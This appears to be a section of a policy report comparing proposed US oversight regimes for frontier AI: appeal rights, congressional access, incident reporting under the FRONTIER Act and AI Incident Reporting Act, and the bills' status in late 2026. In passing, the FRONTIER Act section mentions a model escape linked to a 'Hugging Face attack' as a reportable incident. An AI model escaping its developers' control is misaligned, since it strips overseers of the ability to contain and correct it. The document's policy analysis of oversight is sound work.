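| Safeguard | Merger notification | Drug approval | Export licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public rules on who is covered | Yes | Yes | Yes, except for private letters |
| Time limit on review | 30 days, then usually 30 more after the companies answer a second request | 30 days before a trial; target dates for approval | 90 days, with pauses |
| Written reasons | If the government sues | If the FDA declines to approve the drug | If officials refuse a licence |
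| Appeal | A judge decides whether to stop the deal | FDA hearing, then the courts | Within the Commerce Department, with little access to the courts |
| Access for Congress | Yes | Yes | Yes, including senior members of the minority party |
| Yearly statistics | Yes | Yes | Yes |

De Mooy proposes giving AI developers written reasons, a way to get a restriction lifted and an appeal to another authority, and describes these as minimum rights in drug regulation, aviation and export control. Export control is the weakest of these models because exporters have little access to the courts. An appeal within the same department may correct an honest mistake, but it offers less protection if the head of the department wants to punish the company.

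The older regimes also differ in what happens when officials don't decide in time. A merger or a drug trial can then go ahead, but a company still needs permission to export a controlled product or sell a new drug. De Mooy wants models to go ahead by default, unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why. This default suits a framework that the government calls voluntary, but it might be too risky as a general rule, since a short-staffed agency could let a dangerous model through by missing a deadline.

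Giving Congress access lets elected officials read evidence that the public can't, and it works best when the opposition can use it too. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have to tell ten congressional leaders within 48 hours of receiving a report of an imminent or continuing danger. The ten would be the Speaker, the Senate majority leader, the two minority leaders and six committee chairs, so a party that controlled both houses would hold eight of the ten places. Export law avoids this problem because the minority party can request files too.

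An inspector general, who investigates an agency from within, can examine its confidential files without sending copies outside the agency. De Mooy suggests that a reviewing agency that fails to publish its required reports should have to notify an inspector general or Congress. But a president can remove inspectors general, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025. The White House has no inspector general, which matters if CAISI's staff now report informally to a White House office, as unnamed sources told the Associated Press.

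Yearly statistics would be the easiest safeguard to add. De Mooy asks for the number of models reviewed, how long each review took and how it ended. These figures would reveal nothing about how a model works, and an unusually long review for one company would give Congress a reason to ask questions. The figures wouldn't show whether that review was justified, so somebody would still need access to the file.

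The Center for American Progress would also consider letting Congress override a restriction. Under a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress can cancel an executive action only by passing a law, which the president can veto. An order that expires unless officials renew it would be a more practical check, because they would have to justify it again.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. The draft would have overridden some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced part of it as the FRONTIER Act (Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Trahan told Nolan that AI governance "belongs in a civilian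 agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, down from 15 days in the draft. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the Act's four definitions of an incident don't require any harm, so developers would have to report stolen model weights, and probably an escape like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. They would also send the Under Secretary a summary of internal-use risks every three months, and unredacted copies of the safety documents they publish. California doesn't receive the unredacted copies.

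The maximum penalty would be $1 million for each day a violation continued. If the hidden fault in the earlier example counted as a reportable incident, after three weeks the penalty could exceed the $20 million cost of the delay.

The bill exempts auditors' reports from FOIA but has no equivalent clause for incident reports or internal-use summaries, so developers would have to rely on Exemption 4 for those. State attorneys general could also choose to receive these reports, and the bill doesn't exempt their copies from state public records laws.

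The Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first. An initial order would last up to 45 days, and the developer could demand a hearing where the Secretary would have to disclose the evidence and justify the order. A final order would last 90 days and require written findings, though the Secretary could renew it. Congress would get a copy of any order within three days, and the public would see redacted versions of final orders.

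These are much stronger safeguards than Anthropic had in June, but a court generally couldn't review an initial order until the Secretary had issued a final one. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, so a similar restriction could begin and end before a judge considered it. The bill would also make these orders the only way to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, even for the president. Officials might avoid that limit by giving a different reason, such as the "diversion risks" the Commerce Secretary cited in June.

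The bill does not require the White House to publish the August framework. It would also indefinitely bar states from imposing new duties on developers to report incidents or publish safety information. Lawyers could argue over whether "new" includes the duties already in California's law.

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act covers more than the FRONTIER Act. Developers would have seven days to report certain dangerous capabilities and any incidents, including near misses stopped only by luck or an outsider. The maximum penalty would be $2 million a day. Later regulations would determine which models the act covered. Moran introduced the bill on 25 June, and LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists no other sponsors. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. Each record shows its bill waiting in committee.

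A Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would go further by making government testing compulsory. Developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models to the Energy Department before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In late November, Congress still had no consensus bill, partly because committees were fighting over which should lead (Faisal, 2026, *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*). By then, Obernolte and Trahan had released a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act that included an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department. If a bill doesn't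 pass before this Congress ends on 3 January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress controlled by Democrats.
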